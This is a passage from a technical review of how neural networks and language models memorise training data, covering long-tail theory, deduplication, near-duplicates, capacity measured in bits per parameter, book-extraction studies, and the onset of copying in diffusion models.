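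ImageNet is probably the better guide to the size of the effect. If accuracy on each of its 1,462 affected test images fell by 15 to 40 points, accuracy over the whole test set would fall by roughly 0.4 to 1.2 points. That is well below the 7 points in the theoretical examples, though it leaves out the many effects too small for the search to detect.

Another approach is to keep the rare examples but discourage the model from memorising them. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does this with a penalty during training, on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer images than others. With the penalty, the model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. This pattern fits the theory, but the theory concerns subgroups with a single example, and the classes the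 model failed to learn had up to 79 images. Either those classes consist mostly of subgroups with one image each, or the penalty also blocks some ordinary learning.

The same doubt applies to evidence from differential privacy, which refers here to training methods that guarantee no single example changes the model much. Feldman cites private models that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. The private models did worst on unusual examples, as the theory implies. But these methods also hamper training in other ways, and Feldman expects better techniques to close part of the gap.

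Arpit and colleagues concluded that learning doesn't need memorisation, because they found that some ways of restraining a network make it much worse at fitting random labels while hardly affecting its accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks fitted the real training labels almost perfectly but reached at most 78% test accuracy, so they must have memorised many of those labels. This seems right, because a network that can't memorise a whole dataset of random labels may still be able to memorise the minority of real labels that it can't predict.

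### From labels to whole examples

The argument so far concerns only labels. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) point out in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that memorising labels does not in general require memorising the data points themselves. A label for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits to store, and a model can store that an odd-looking bird is a bird without storing the photograph.

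For language models the distinction is less clear, because each "label" is the next token. A model that memorises 50 successive labels has memorised a 50-token passage. But the long-tail argument justifies memorising a token only if similar contexts will recur and are followed by the same token. Most of the wording of a rare web page doesn't meet that condition.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, showed that a learner may have to store whole examples, including irrelevant details. One of their tasks is a simplified form of language modelling. Each subgroup of the data has its own reference string of $d$ random bits. A training example is a prefix of that string, cut off at a random point, with a small share of the bits flipped as noise. The model later receives another prefix from the same subgroup,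 cut off at a different point, and has to predict the next bit.

The question could fall at any position, and no bit helps to predict another. For a single subgroup without noise, they prove that the model must store at least

$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1-h(2\varepsilon)\bigr)\ \text{bits},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall from the best possible accuracy and $h$ is the binary entropy function, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin. With a reference string of 1,000 bits, the training example contains about 500 on average. A learner that comes within one percentage point of the best accuracy must store at least 430 of them.

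Adding noise makes some of the stored information useless. The learner can't distinguish the bits that the noise flipped from the rest, so it stores the errors too. To count only this excess, Brown and colleagues measure $I(X;M\mid P)$, the information that the model $M$ gives about its training data $X$ to someone who already knows the population $P$, including every reference string. When there are as many equally common subgroups as training examples, about 37% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. As accuracy approaches the best possible, the model must contain nearly all the information in those examples, including the noise.

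Their other task resembles image labelling. Each class has a small, randomly chosen set of fixed features, and the remaining features are random bits. A learner can't tell the fixed features from the random ones by seeing one example, so it has to store a large part of both. The team trained logistic regression and neural network classifiers on synthetic data, then tried to reconstruct the examples seen only once by querying the models. They recovered more than 97% of the bits on average.

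These results depend on the strong assumption that subgroups are independent, so nothing the model learns from one helps with another. Brown and colleagues believe that weaker versions would hold without this assumption, but they do not prove it. The sample size must also be in the right range for the number of subgroups $N$. With $N \log N$ examples or more, there is likely to be no subgroup with only one example. The theorems also measure information but don't show that anyone could extract it in practice. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether the conclusions apply to typical datasets.

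Feldman and colleagues later worked out how much a model must memorise when a subgroup has more than one example. For clusters that follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, the amount of information is at least proportional to $d/n$, where $n$ is now the number of examples from that cluster. For the task with fixed and accidental features, it falls much faster, in proportion to $d/2^{2n}$, so each further example cuts it to about a quarter. This is because comparing examples exposes the accidental features, since a fixed feature can't differ between two members of a class. Simple algorithms come close to these lower limits, at least while examples are few, so the need to memorise fades as similar examples accumulate.

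This may apply less to real text than to the string task, where future data repeats the wording of the training data almost exactly. Real text that recurs word for word, such as a licence or a famous poem, tends to have many copies in the training data already, so it isn't rare. The content of a rare news story usually recurs in different wording. Chang and colleagues' experiments with invented passages suggest that models can learn such content from varied wordings without favouring any one of them.

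The feature task applies better to language models. If only one training document describes an obscure town, there is no way to tell during training whether the mayor's name, the population or the date of the flood will matter later, so storing all of them, and perhaps a phone number as well, can help accuracy. This is a fair argument that accurate language models must store many specific details from rare documents, but it doesn't show that they must be able to recite 50 tokens in a row.

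### What the view predicts

Feldman's theorem concerns the finished model, so it applies only indirectly to training length. If extra passes over the same data mainly help the model fit the remaining examples that appear only once in the data, accuracy on new data should rise along with memorisation, with most of the gain on rare cases. If memorisation keeps rising after held-out accuracy has peaked, the view doesn't explain the further memorisation. Longer training on new data should reduce the need to memorise a subgroup once it has several examples, but should also bring in rarer subgroups that have only one.

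Larger models should memorise more and gain most on rare cases. In the tasks that Brown and colleagues study, an accurate model must be big enough to hold a fixed fraction of the training set, even though a far smaller model would suffice if the learner had enough data. Making a model smaller should hurt accuracy most for small groups. In Feldman's calculation for a ten-class problem with 5,000 subgroups in a Zipf distribution, capping every example's memorisation score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for a group with 50,000 training examples and about 3.5 points for one with 10,000. Feldman and Zhang expect shorter training to have a similarly uneven effect.

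On this view, the need to memorise examples from a subgroup depends on how many different examples of it are sampled. Ten copies of one photograph contain no more information about a species than one copy does. Upweighting a rare example may help the model to fit it, and this is one reason developers reweight minority groups, but only new examples of the same kind reduce the need to memorise. Deduplication should therefore lower accuracy only slightly, as long as one copy of everything remains. A model trained to high accuracy on a corpus with no repeated text should still memorise a good deal of it.

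## The view that verbatim memorisation comes from repeated text and can be avoided

A rival view is that language models can be accurate without reproducing much of their training data verbatim. On this view, a model memorises a passage mainly because it is trained on the same text many times, so developers can prevent most copying, with little loss of accuracy, by removing the repeats.

### Removing duplicates

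Web corpora contain a lot of repeated text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a garbled 61-word sentence about wedding ideas 61,036 times in C4, a corpus of about 360 million web documents whose creators had already removed many duplicates. The team wrote two programs to find the rest. One deletes repeats of any 50-token stretch that occurs in more than one document, which removed about 7% of C4's tokens. The other compares whole documents and identified about 3% of them as near-duplicates.

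They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the original corpus and one on each cleaned version. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted a generated token as copied if it was part of a 50-token stretch that matched the training data exactly.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one epoch | Copied tokens after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
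| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated 50-token stretches removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14 after one epoch and 6 to 9 after two. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the original model, and the one trained without repeated stretches of text did better on Wikipedia. The models trained on deduplicated data did worse only on held-out pages that had near-copies in the original training data, where the original model could benefit from having memorised those copies.

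*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that deduplicating C4 raised held-out loss. But the models had only 146 million parameters and were trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. They were also tested on ordinary C4 text, which contains duplicates, so the loss may have risen partly because models trained on deduplicated data could recite less of the repeated text.

Deleting repeated text could still make a model worse at some tasks without raising its average loss. Lee and colleagues point out that some tasks, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up, require memorisation. Deleting repeated strings might also remove the attribution of a quotation but leave the quotation itself. They didn't test for either problem.

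### How steeply copying rises with the number of copies

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters reproduce a text that occurs a given number of times in the training corpus. They counted the copies of each 100-character sequence in the corpus, generated large amounts of text with the models, and checked how often each sequence appeared in the output.

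A model that drew passages at random from its training data would produce a passage with ten copies ten times as often as a passage with one. The real models produced it about 1,000 times as often. If the rate follows a power law over this range, the exponent is about 3, so doubling the number of copies multiplies the rate by about eight.

Doubling the number of epochs also doubles how many times the model sees each text, but it only roughly tripled the memorisation rate in the model tested. The number of exact copies therefore can't fully explain the steep curve. Texts that occur often on the web probably differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being more formulaic or having more near-copies.

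Kandpal and colleagues also took two of the models Lee's team had trained and generated a million samples from each. The model trained on the original data reproduced about 1.4 million different 400-character sequences from its training data, and the model trained on deduplicated data reproduced about 68,000, roughly a twentieth as many. This confirms the earlier result with another measure, but it isn't an independent replication, because the models are the same.

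### Near-duplicates

Near-copies that escape deduplication also contribute to memorisation. For an early version of *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted exact and altered copies of 100-token passages in the data used to fine-tune a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They tested how well a membership inference method could distinguish planted passages from similar unseen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single copy gave a score of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. Keeping one of the ten exact and changing four tokens in each of the other nine lowered the score only to 0.87.

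The fuller study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), converts such scores into an equivalent number of exact copies. A near-duplicate with a score of 0.6 contributes 60% as much to the memorisation of the original passage as another exact copy would.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token stretches | 0.83 |
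| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Suppose a corpus contains two exact copies of a passage and ten versions with a tenth of their tokens changed. If each altered version contributes 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, the ten versions are equivalent to six copies, for a total of eight. Deleting one exact copy lowers the total only to seven.

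Shared wording contributes much more to memorisation than shared meaning. A passage with 15 of its tokens replaced at random, which badly damages its sense, contributed 0.43 times as much as an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases. This supports the idea that a model can learn content without memorising its exact wording. Chang and colleagues used invented passages to show that a model can learn content from varied wordings, and Shilov and colleagues find that varied wordings do little to make a model memorise any one of them.

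The claim that developers can easily remove the repetition is harder to defend. SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens, had already been stripped of near-identical documents. Researchers picked 100 sequences that each still occurred about 1,000 times in it, and estimated that each also had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 single-token edits. Removing repeated 50-token stretches would still leave about 2,500 near-duplicates per sequence within 20 edits. These sequences are unusually common, so the figures don't apply to a typical page. Stricter filters would catch more near-duplicates but would also delete useful text and break up documents.

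Near-duplicates also complicate studies that rely on how often text naturally repeats in the training data, including Kandpal's. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed, and that 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. The steep rise in memorisation with the number of exact copies may therefore be partly due to near-duplicates that these studies didn't count.

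### Inserting text under controlled conditions

Controlling how often a text appears in training is a cleaner way to find out how much repetition a model needs to memorise it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, resumed training Pythia models from intermediate checkpoints on their usual data, but replaced a few sequences with recent web text that the models couldn't have seen. They also trained a control model from the same checkpoint without the inserted text. They measured the longest stretch of each inserted sequence that the model could reproduce by greedy decoding.

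To test a single exposure, Huang and colleagues inserted a sequence once and continued training for 200 steps. The length of text the model could recite peaked 25 to 100 steps after the insertion. With batches of 128 sequences, a model with 6.9 billion parameters reached an average of only 12 tokens. Larger batches lowered the figure, as expected, because each example contributes a smaller share of the average gradient. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. They conclude that a model with fewer than 6.9 billion parameters is extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary sequence from one exposure.

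The models recited longer stretches of text when sequences were repeated. A model with 2.8 billion parameters memorised more from sequences shown 20 times than a model with 160 million did from sequences shown 40 times. The team didn't identify a minimum number of repetitions, which probably depends on the text, the model and the spacing between repetitions.

Models also memorised more when the team inserted the text late in training, after the models had become better at predicting language. They usually memorised ordinary text better than the same tokens in random order. If models stored memorised text separately and used rare strings to look it up, one would expect them to memorise the shuffled text at least as well.

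Other tests suggest why general language ability helps. At the smaller model size, the control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorised sequences without having seen them. The team also replaced parts of the model's internal processing of the prompt with values from unrelated text. Some memorised tokens changed, but others did not because they depended on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on its opening bracket. A model seems to store some parts of a passage and predict the rest as it would any other text.

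This complicates the claim that accuracy and copying are separable. A model can be accurate without reciting its training data, but accuracy makes it easier for the model to memorise whatever the data repeats. Removing a memorised passage afterwards is also difficult. Huang and colleagues tested three methods meant to make a small model forget chosen passages. When they shifted or slightly reworded the prompts, the share of passages they could extract in full rose from 22% to 56% for two of the methods.

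Developers might remove memorised content more successfully if they plan for it during training. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes Memorization Sinks, a method that gives each sequence its own set of neurons for memorised content, so that developers can remove that content without harming general ability. The entanglement that Huang's team found may therefore result from ordinary training and not occur with every method.

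### Text that models memorise after few copies

The main objection to the repetition view is that models can recite many passages that appear only a few times in the corpus. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorted the passages that Pythia models had memorised into three groups. A passage counted as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

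They call memorisation "recitation" when the corpus contains more than five exact copies of the passage. "Reconstruction" covers passages that follow a simple repeating or counting pattern, such as the numbers from 181 to 202, which a model could produce without having seen that sequence. "Recollection" covers the rest, which are rare passages that follow neither pattern.

| Parameters | Memorised passages | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
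|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 411,000 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 billion | 1,033,000 | 85.1% | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| 12 billion | 1,871,000 | 83.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |

The shares for the largest model come from the study's counts, which don't match the percentages listed beside them (84.6%, 4.1% and 11.3%). Either way, recitation accounts for more than four-fifths of the total, even though these models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. But the largest model also recollected about 250,000 rare passages. Recollection grew about 14-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while recitation grew about fourfold.

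Defenders of the repetition view reply that much of this text isn't really rare or memorised. Huang and colleagues examined the infrequent sequences that Pythia 6.9B seemed to have memorised, which were 6% of the memorised sequences in their sample. They classified 54% of these infrequent sequences as templates whose variable content usually appeared in the prompt, 21% as slight variants of other texts, 17% as repeating or counting patterns, and 8% as combinations of common phrases. In some cases, a version of the model saved before it was trained on the sequence could already produce it.

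Prashanth and colleagues' examples of recollection support this reply. One is a Bible passage with four exact copies and another is a legal standard with five, but both kinds of text circulate in many slightly different versions. Some of the recollected code consists of numbered functions, a pattern that the team's simple test missed. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using classifiers trained on attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. The classifiers often confused the three groups, and the paper argues that recollection isn't a distinct form of memorisation.

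However, one of Prashanth's own findings fits the reply less well. Among rare passages, those with more similar texts in the corpus were no more likely to be memorised, and sometimes less likely. This seems to conflict with the experiments on near-duplicates. It may be because Prashanth searched for texts with similar openings, and when several texts begin alike but continue differently, the opening no longer identifies one continuation.

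The reply is most convincing for long passages that a model has seen only once. Huang's insertion experiment supports it, and so does Liu and colleagues' finding that models could still complete only a small share of passages after near-copies were deleted. It is less convincing for text with two to five copies. Prashanth and colleagues found that each extra copy of a rare passage made memorisation more likely, so a few copies may sometimes be enough. Huang's single-exposure test also used only 16 sequences and their scrambled versions, and no model larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

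The reply also doesn't rule out that models store short secrets. Twelve tokens could include a name and part of an address. The models reproduced about five tokens of scrambled text after one exposure, which is probably a better guide to how much of a random number they would reproduce.

Finally, if models memorise rare text because the training data contains near-copies of it, this supports the claim that repetition causes memorisation but weakens the claim that developers can avoid it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that any method fast enough to deduplicate hundreds of gigabytes will miss some repeats. So although deduplication greatly reduces copying, it does not guarantee that a model won't reproduce a particular passage.

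### What the view predicts

The repetition view's strongest prediction is about sampling. Memorisation should rise steeply with the number of times a text appears in training, if near-copies are also counted at a reduced weight. Deliberately sampling some text more often should therefore undo some of the benefit of deduplication. If the extra copies are reworded, a model should be able to learn from them with much less copying.

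Training for longer should increase verbatim memorisation if it repeats the same data. New data without repeats should add little memorisation, and it may weaken what the model has already stored. But better models memorise repeated text more readily, so repeats seen late in training should have more effect than those seen early. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, which follows the training of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, reports that memorisation was greater for frequently repeated text and strongly biased towards recently seen data.

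If this view is right, larger models should need fewer repetitions to memorise a text, but models of any size should be unable to recite most text that appears only once. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) found that even the 12-billion-parameter deduplicated Pythia model had not memorised most of its training text. The view would be hard to defend if much larger models could recite long, unpredictable passages after one exposure, with no near-copies anywhere in the data.

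## The view that models store a limited number of bits

On the capacity view, a model with spare capacity can store its training texts individually. Once the data contains more information than the model can hold, the model does better by learning patterns that many texts share. Morris and colleagues made this idea testable by measuring memorisation in bits.

### Memorisation as a saving in code length

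Any model that assigns probabilities to text can also compress it. An encoder that uses the model needs about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits to write down a text $x$ with probability $p(x)$, so a text that the model predicts well takes few bits. If a text takes fewer bits to write down with the model than without it, the model must contain the missing information:

$$\text{mem}(x) = H(x) - H(x\mid\hat\theta).$$

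Here $H(x)$ is the length of the shortest description of the text $x$, and $H(x\mid\hat\theta)$ is the length of its shortest description for someone who has the trained model $\hat\theta$.

Much of this saving comes from knowing the language. To separate that part, Morris and colleagues use a second model $\theta$, called the reference, which represents what anyone could predict from general patterns. The saving that remains is what they call unintended memorisation:

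$$\text{mem}_U(x) = H(x\mid\theta) - H(x\mid\theta,\hat\theta),$$

and they count the rest, $\text{mem}(x)-\text{mem}_U(x)$, as generalisation. Nobody can compute shortest descriptions, so they estimate them from the models' probabilities. Someone with both models would encode each text with whichever gives it the higher probability, so the estimate becomes

$$\text{mem}_U(x) \approx \max\bigl(0,\ \log_2 p_{\hat\theta}(x) - \log_2 p_{\theta}(x)\bigr).$$

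Suppose a 50-token passage takes 400 bits to encode without a language model, 150 bits with the reference model, and 1.5 bits with the trained model. The trained model gives each token a probability of 0.98. The total saving is 398.5 bits, of which 250 are generalisation and 148.5 are unintended memorisation. If the trained model needed 100 bits instead, it would still have memorised 50 bits of the passage, although no extraction test would detect them.

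The result depends on the choice of reference. If the reference has also memorised a text, as it probably has with a common software licence, the formula counts the stored wording as generalisation. With a weak reference, the formula counts ordinary knowledge of the language as memorisation.

### Filling a model with random strings

Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which rule out generalisation, to find the most a model can store. Each string has 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. No string helps to predict another, so if a trained model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, the difference must be information the model has stored.

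When small GPT-style models were trained for a million steps each on larger and larger sets of strings, the number of stored bits rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. By this estimate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 strings in full. Given 20,000 strings, it would still store about 3.6 million bits, roughly a quarter of the information in the set.

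The plateau was 3.51 bits per parameter for training at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%, so precision isn't the main limit on capacity.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found the same plateau in adapters, which are small sets of new parameters that developers train on top of a frozen model. When the training strings contained 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 million bits, an adapter with 197,000 parameters stored 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000 bits respectively. It shortened the encoding of each unseen string by less than a quarter of a bit, so the stored information was specific to the training strings.

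### What happens with real text

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text without duplicates. Unintended memorisation rose with the size of the dataset until the data contained about as much information as the model could hold. With larger datasets, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise.

The benefit of learning a general pattern grows with the number of training texts. Suppose a pattern takes 1,000 bits of capacity to learn and shortens the encoding of every text by one bit. With 500 training texts, learning the pattern saves 500 bits, so the model would save more by using the same capacity to store particular texts. With a million texts, the pattern saves a million bits. Training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but a model with limited capacity can reach a low loss on a large dataset only by learning such patterns.

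The decline is an average over many texts. Even in the deduplicated data, Morris and colleagues found one rare sequence that a model could reproduce in full from its first token. Training went through the data many times, so this is not a case of memorisation after a single exposure.

Morris and colleagues compare these capacities with a recent model that has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

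$$8\times10^{9}\times 3.6 = 2.88\times10^{10}\ \text{bits} = 3.6\ \text{gigabytes},$$

which is about 0.05% of the corpus. That leaves one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. The 7 terabytes amount to less than 4 bits per token, which is closer to the size of compressed text. As plain text, 15 trillion tokens would take up around 60 terabytes, and the share would be nearer 0.006%.

Such a model can't contain a copy of its whole corpus, even in compressed form. The exact percentage is an extrapolation, since the models in the conference version of *How much can language models memorize?* have at most 1.5 billion parameters. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion.

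### How many facts a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured models' capacity to store facts rather than exact wording. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies, each giving a person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They chose the facts at random and usually changed the wording each time a biography appeared.

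They divide the information a model has learned by its number of parameters $P$:

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}.$$

$N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names (160 million), and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of facts about one person. $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's losses on names and facts, each summed over the tokens that carry information. $e^{p_2}$ is roughly the number of combinations the model spreads its probability over, so it falls to 1 when the model has memorised every fact about a person.

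The facts in each person's biography contain 47.6 bits of information. With a million people, identifying which names are in the dataset adds about 7 bits per person, for a total of about 55 million bits. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter, so a model would need about 27 million parameters to store all the biographies. After 100 exposures, the best models stored only about 1 bit per parameter, so a model would need roughly twice as many parameters to store the same facts.

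At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a less optimistic estimate, that learning every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take a trillion parameters and 100 epochs. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reverses the calculation and estimates a model's undisclosed parameter count from the facts it can recall.

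Varied wording didn't reduce the number of facts a model could store. When each person had only one biography, repeated 1,000 times, the model could store slightly fewer facts, because it used some of its capacity to store sentence structures.

### Why the estimates differ

The 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures partly measure different things. The 3.6-bit figure counts every bit the model stores about random strings, whereas the 2-bit figure, which comes from biographies, leaves out whatever the model learned about grammar and sentence templates.

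Training length also affects the estimates. Tan and colleagues used random strings to measure the same models after different numbers of training steps. They also compared adapters attached to the attention layers, which combine information from earlier tokens, with adapters attached to the MLP layers, which process each position separately.

| Parameters trained | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
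|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model (2.2 million) | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Adapter on both kinds of layer (197,000) | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on MLP layers (38,000) | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on attention layers (37,000) | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

The values are in bits per trained parameter. All were still rising when training ended, although by then doubling the amount of training added only 2–7%. A short experiment therefore measures how fast a model stores information as well as how much it can hold.

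In another test, Tan and colleagues showed that something other than storage capacity can lower an estimate. An adapter on a frozen network with random parameters stored only 0.71 bits per parameter because the network couldn't express confident predictions. When they added a single trainable number that scaled the network's outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on a pretrained network with the same addition. The low first estimate therefore doesn't show that storage depends on what the network learned beforehand.

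Architecture seems to matter most when training is short. Allen-Zhu and Li found that removing all MLP layers hardly changed a model's capacity after 1,000 exposures but cut it by more than a third after 100. Measured capacity can also vary widely between very different tasks. For small models learning random labels, Song and Ye (2026) measured 0.785 bits per parameter in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*

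In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that capacity grows in proportion to model size. They argue that earlier researchers trained models too briefly and tuned the training settings too little. They searched for the narrowest single-layer model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, using up to 40,000 exposures per fact and extensive tuning. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920.

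However, that result excludes the embedding table, which holds a separate list of adjustable numbers for every person or place in the dataset. The table grows with the data and contains 99% of the parameters in the largest case. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues find 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets.

They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which shrinks the table. The model then needed a width of 45 instead of 6. Dividing the information in the facts by the total number of parameters gives about 1.8 to 2.2 bits per parameter in these cases too. Their work is good evidence that poor tuning can distort capacity estimates, but its totals support a limit of about 2 bits per parameter for facts that a model must recall perfectly.

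### A small average does not protect a particular text

The average of one bit per 520 tokens is a poor guide to how much of any one text a model has memorised. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and a model that has never seen it needs 3 bits to encode each one. Storing the whole novel takes 300,000 bits, or about 0.001% of the capacity of the model with 8 billion parameters. That model could in principle store 96,000 such novels.

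*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* shows how uneven memorisation can be. The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a corpus of nearly 200,000 books. They picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and books by authors suing Meta. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and measured probabilistic extraction with 50-token prompts.

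Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, counting a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it. For most of the 200 books, such passages covered less than 2% of the text, but they covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of *1984*. The table shows how much of the Harry Potter book and of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, lies in passages that the model would produce with at least a given probability.

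| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

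The researchers also generated the whole Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and then repeatedly fed its output back to it, adding the next chapter heading wherever it stopped. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering four whole books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot.

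Differences in capacity don't explain these results. All three models in the table trained on Books3. Pythia 12B could store the Harry Potter book many times over but has memorised almost none of it. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B, yet has memorised far less of the book. The limit applies to the total a model stores, so other factors must determine which texts it memorises. The researchers suspected that popular books had more copies and quotations elsewhere in the training data, which would fit the repetition view.

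### How texts compete for capacity

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare how a model divides its capacity to packing a knapsack, where each bit of capacity goes to whatever lowers the overall loss most. The value of storing a fact depends on how often it comes up in training, so a rare fact has to compete for capacity with more common patterns in the rest of the data.

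To test this, they mixed 320,000 invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training data, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it recalled almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Larger models learned the biographies at lower shares, as the account predicts, because they had capacity left after learning the more valuable patterns.

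Allen-Zhu and Li found similar competition. When seven-eighths of the training tokens came from useless biographies, the model stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures. When each useful text began with a special token, the model stored half as much instead, so marking useful text helps a model use its capacity better. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge leaves orders of magnitude less room for random facts than the number of parameters suggests.

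Models may also leave much of their capacity unused. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the answers of a training task. An adapter trained directly on those answers stored 92% of the information in the secrets. An identical adapter that learned only from rewards for its own answers stored none, because it rarely produced a secret and so received no reward for one.

### What the view predicts

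Repeating the same data should raise the total amount a model stores until it approaches its capacity, with each epoch adding less than the one before. Adding new data should raise the total only while the model has spare capacity. After that, the average amount stored per text should fall as the model uses more of its capacity for patterns shared across texts.

A model with twice as many parameters should be able to store about twice as many bits, so it should memorise more of the same training data. But if developers follow the common recipe of 20 training tokens per parameter, capacity stays at 3.6 / 20 = 0.18 bits per training token at every model size. The view therefore gives no reason to expect larger models trained this way to memorise a greater share of their data on average, although they may still memorise more of the texts that appear often.

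Sampling a text more often should give it a larger share of the model's capacity, though the effect may be small until the sampling frequency passes a threshold. In a full model, this should leave less capacity for other texts. Deduplication should therefore reduce the memorisation of repeated passages but free capacity for text that appears only once, so the total number of stored bits may hardly change.

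## What happens when training repeats the same data

Each extra epoch lowers the loss on the training data. Some of the improvement comes from learning patterns that also hold for new data, and some from memorising details of individual examples. If a model learned the useful patterns first, a developer could stop at the right epoch and get the accuracy without most of the memorisation.

Two findings from 2017 made this idea plausible. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit randomly assigned labels, so a network can fit its training data without learning a rule. Arpit and colleagues compared training on real and noisy data, and found that networks learn simple patterns before they fit the noise. Song and Ye point out that, in the same comparison, extra capacity sped up fitting more on noisy data than on real data. A larger network might therefore store the noise sooner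 after learning the patterns.

### The delay before diffusion models start copying

*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin et al., 2025) measured this delay in image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. The researchers trained these models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance from the closest training photograph was less than a third of its distance from the second closest.

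In a model with 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs $n$. Copying began at a time proportional to $n$:

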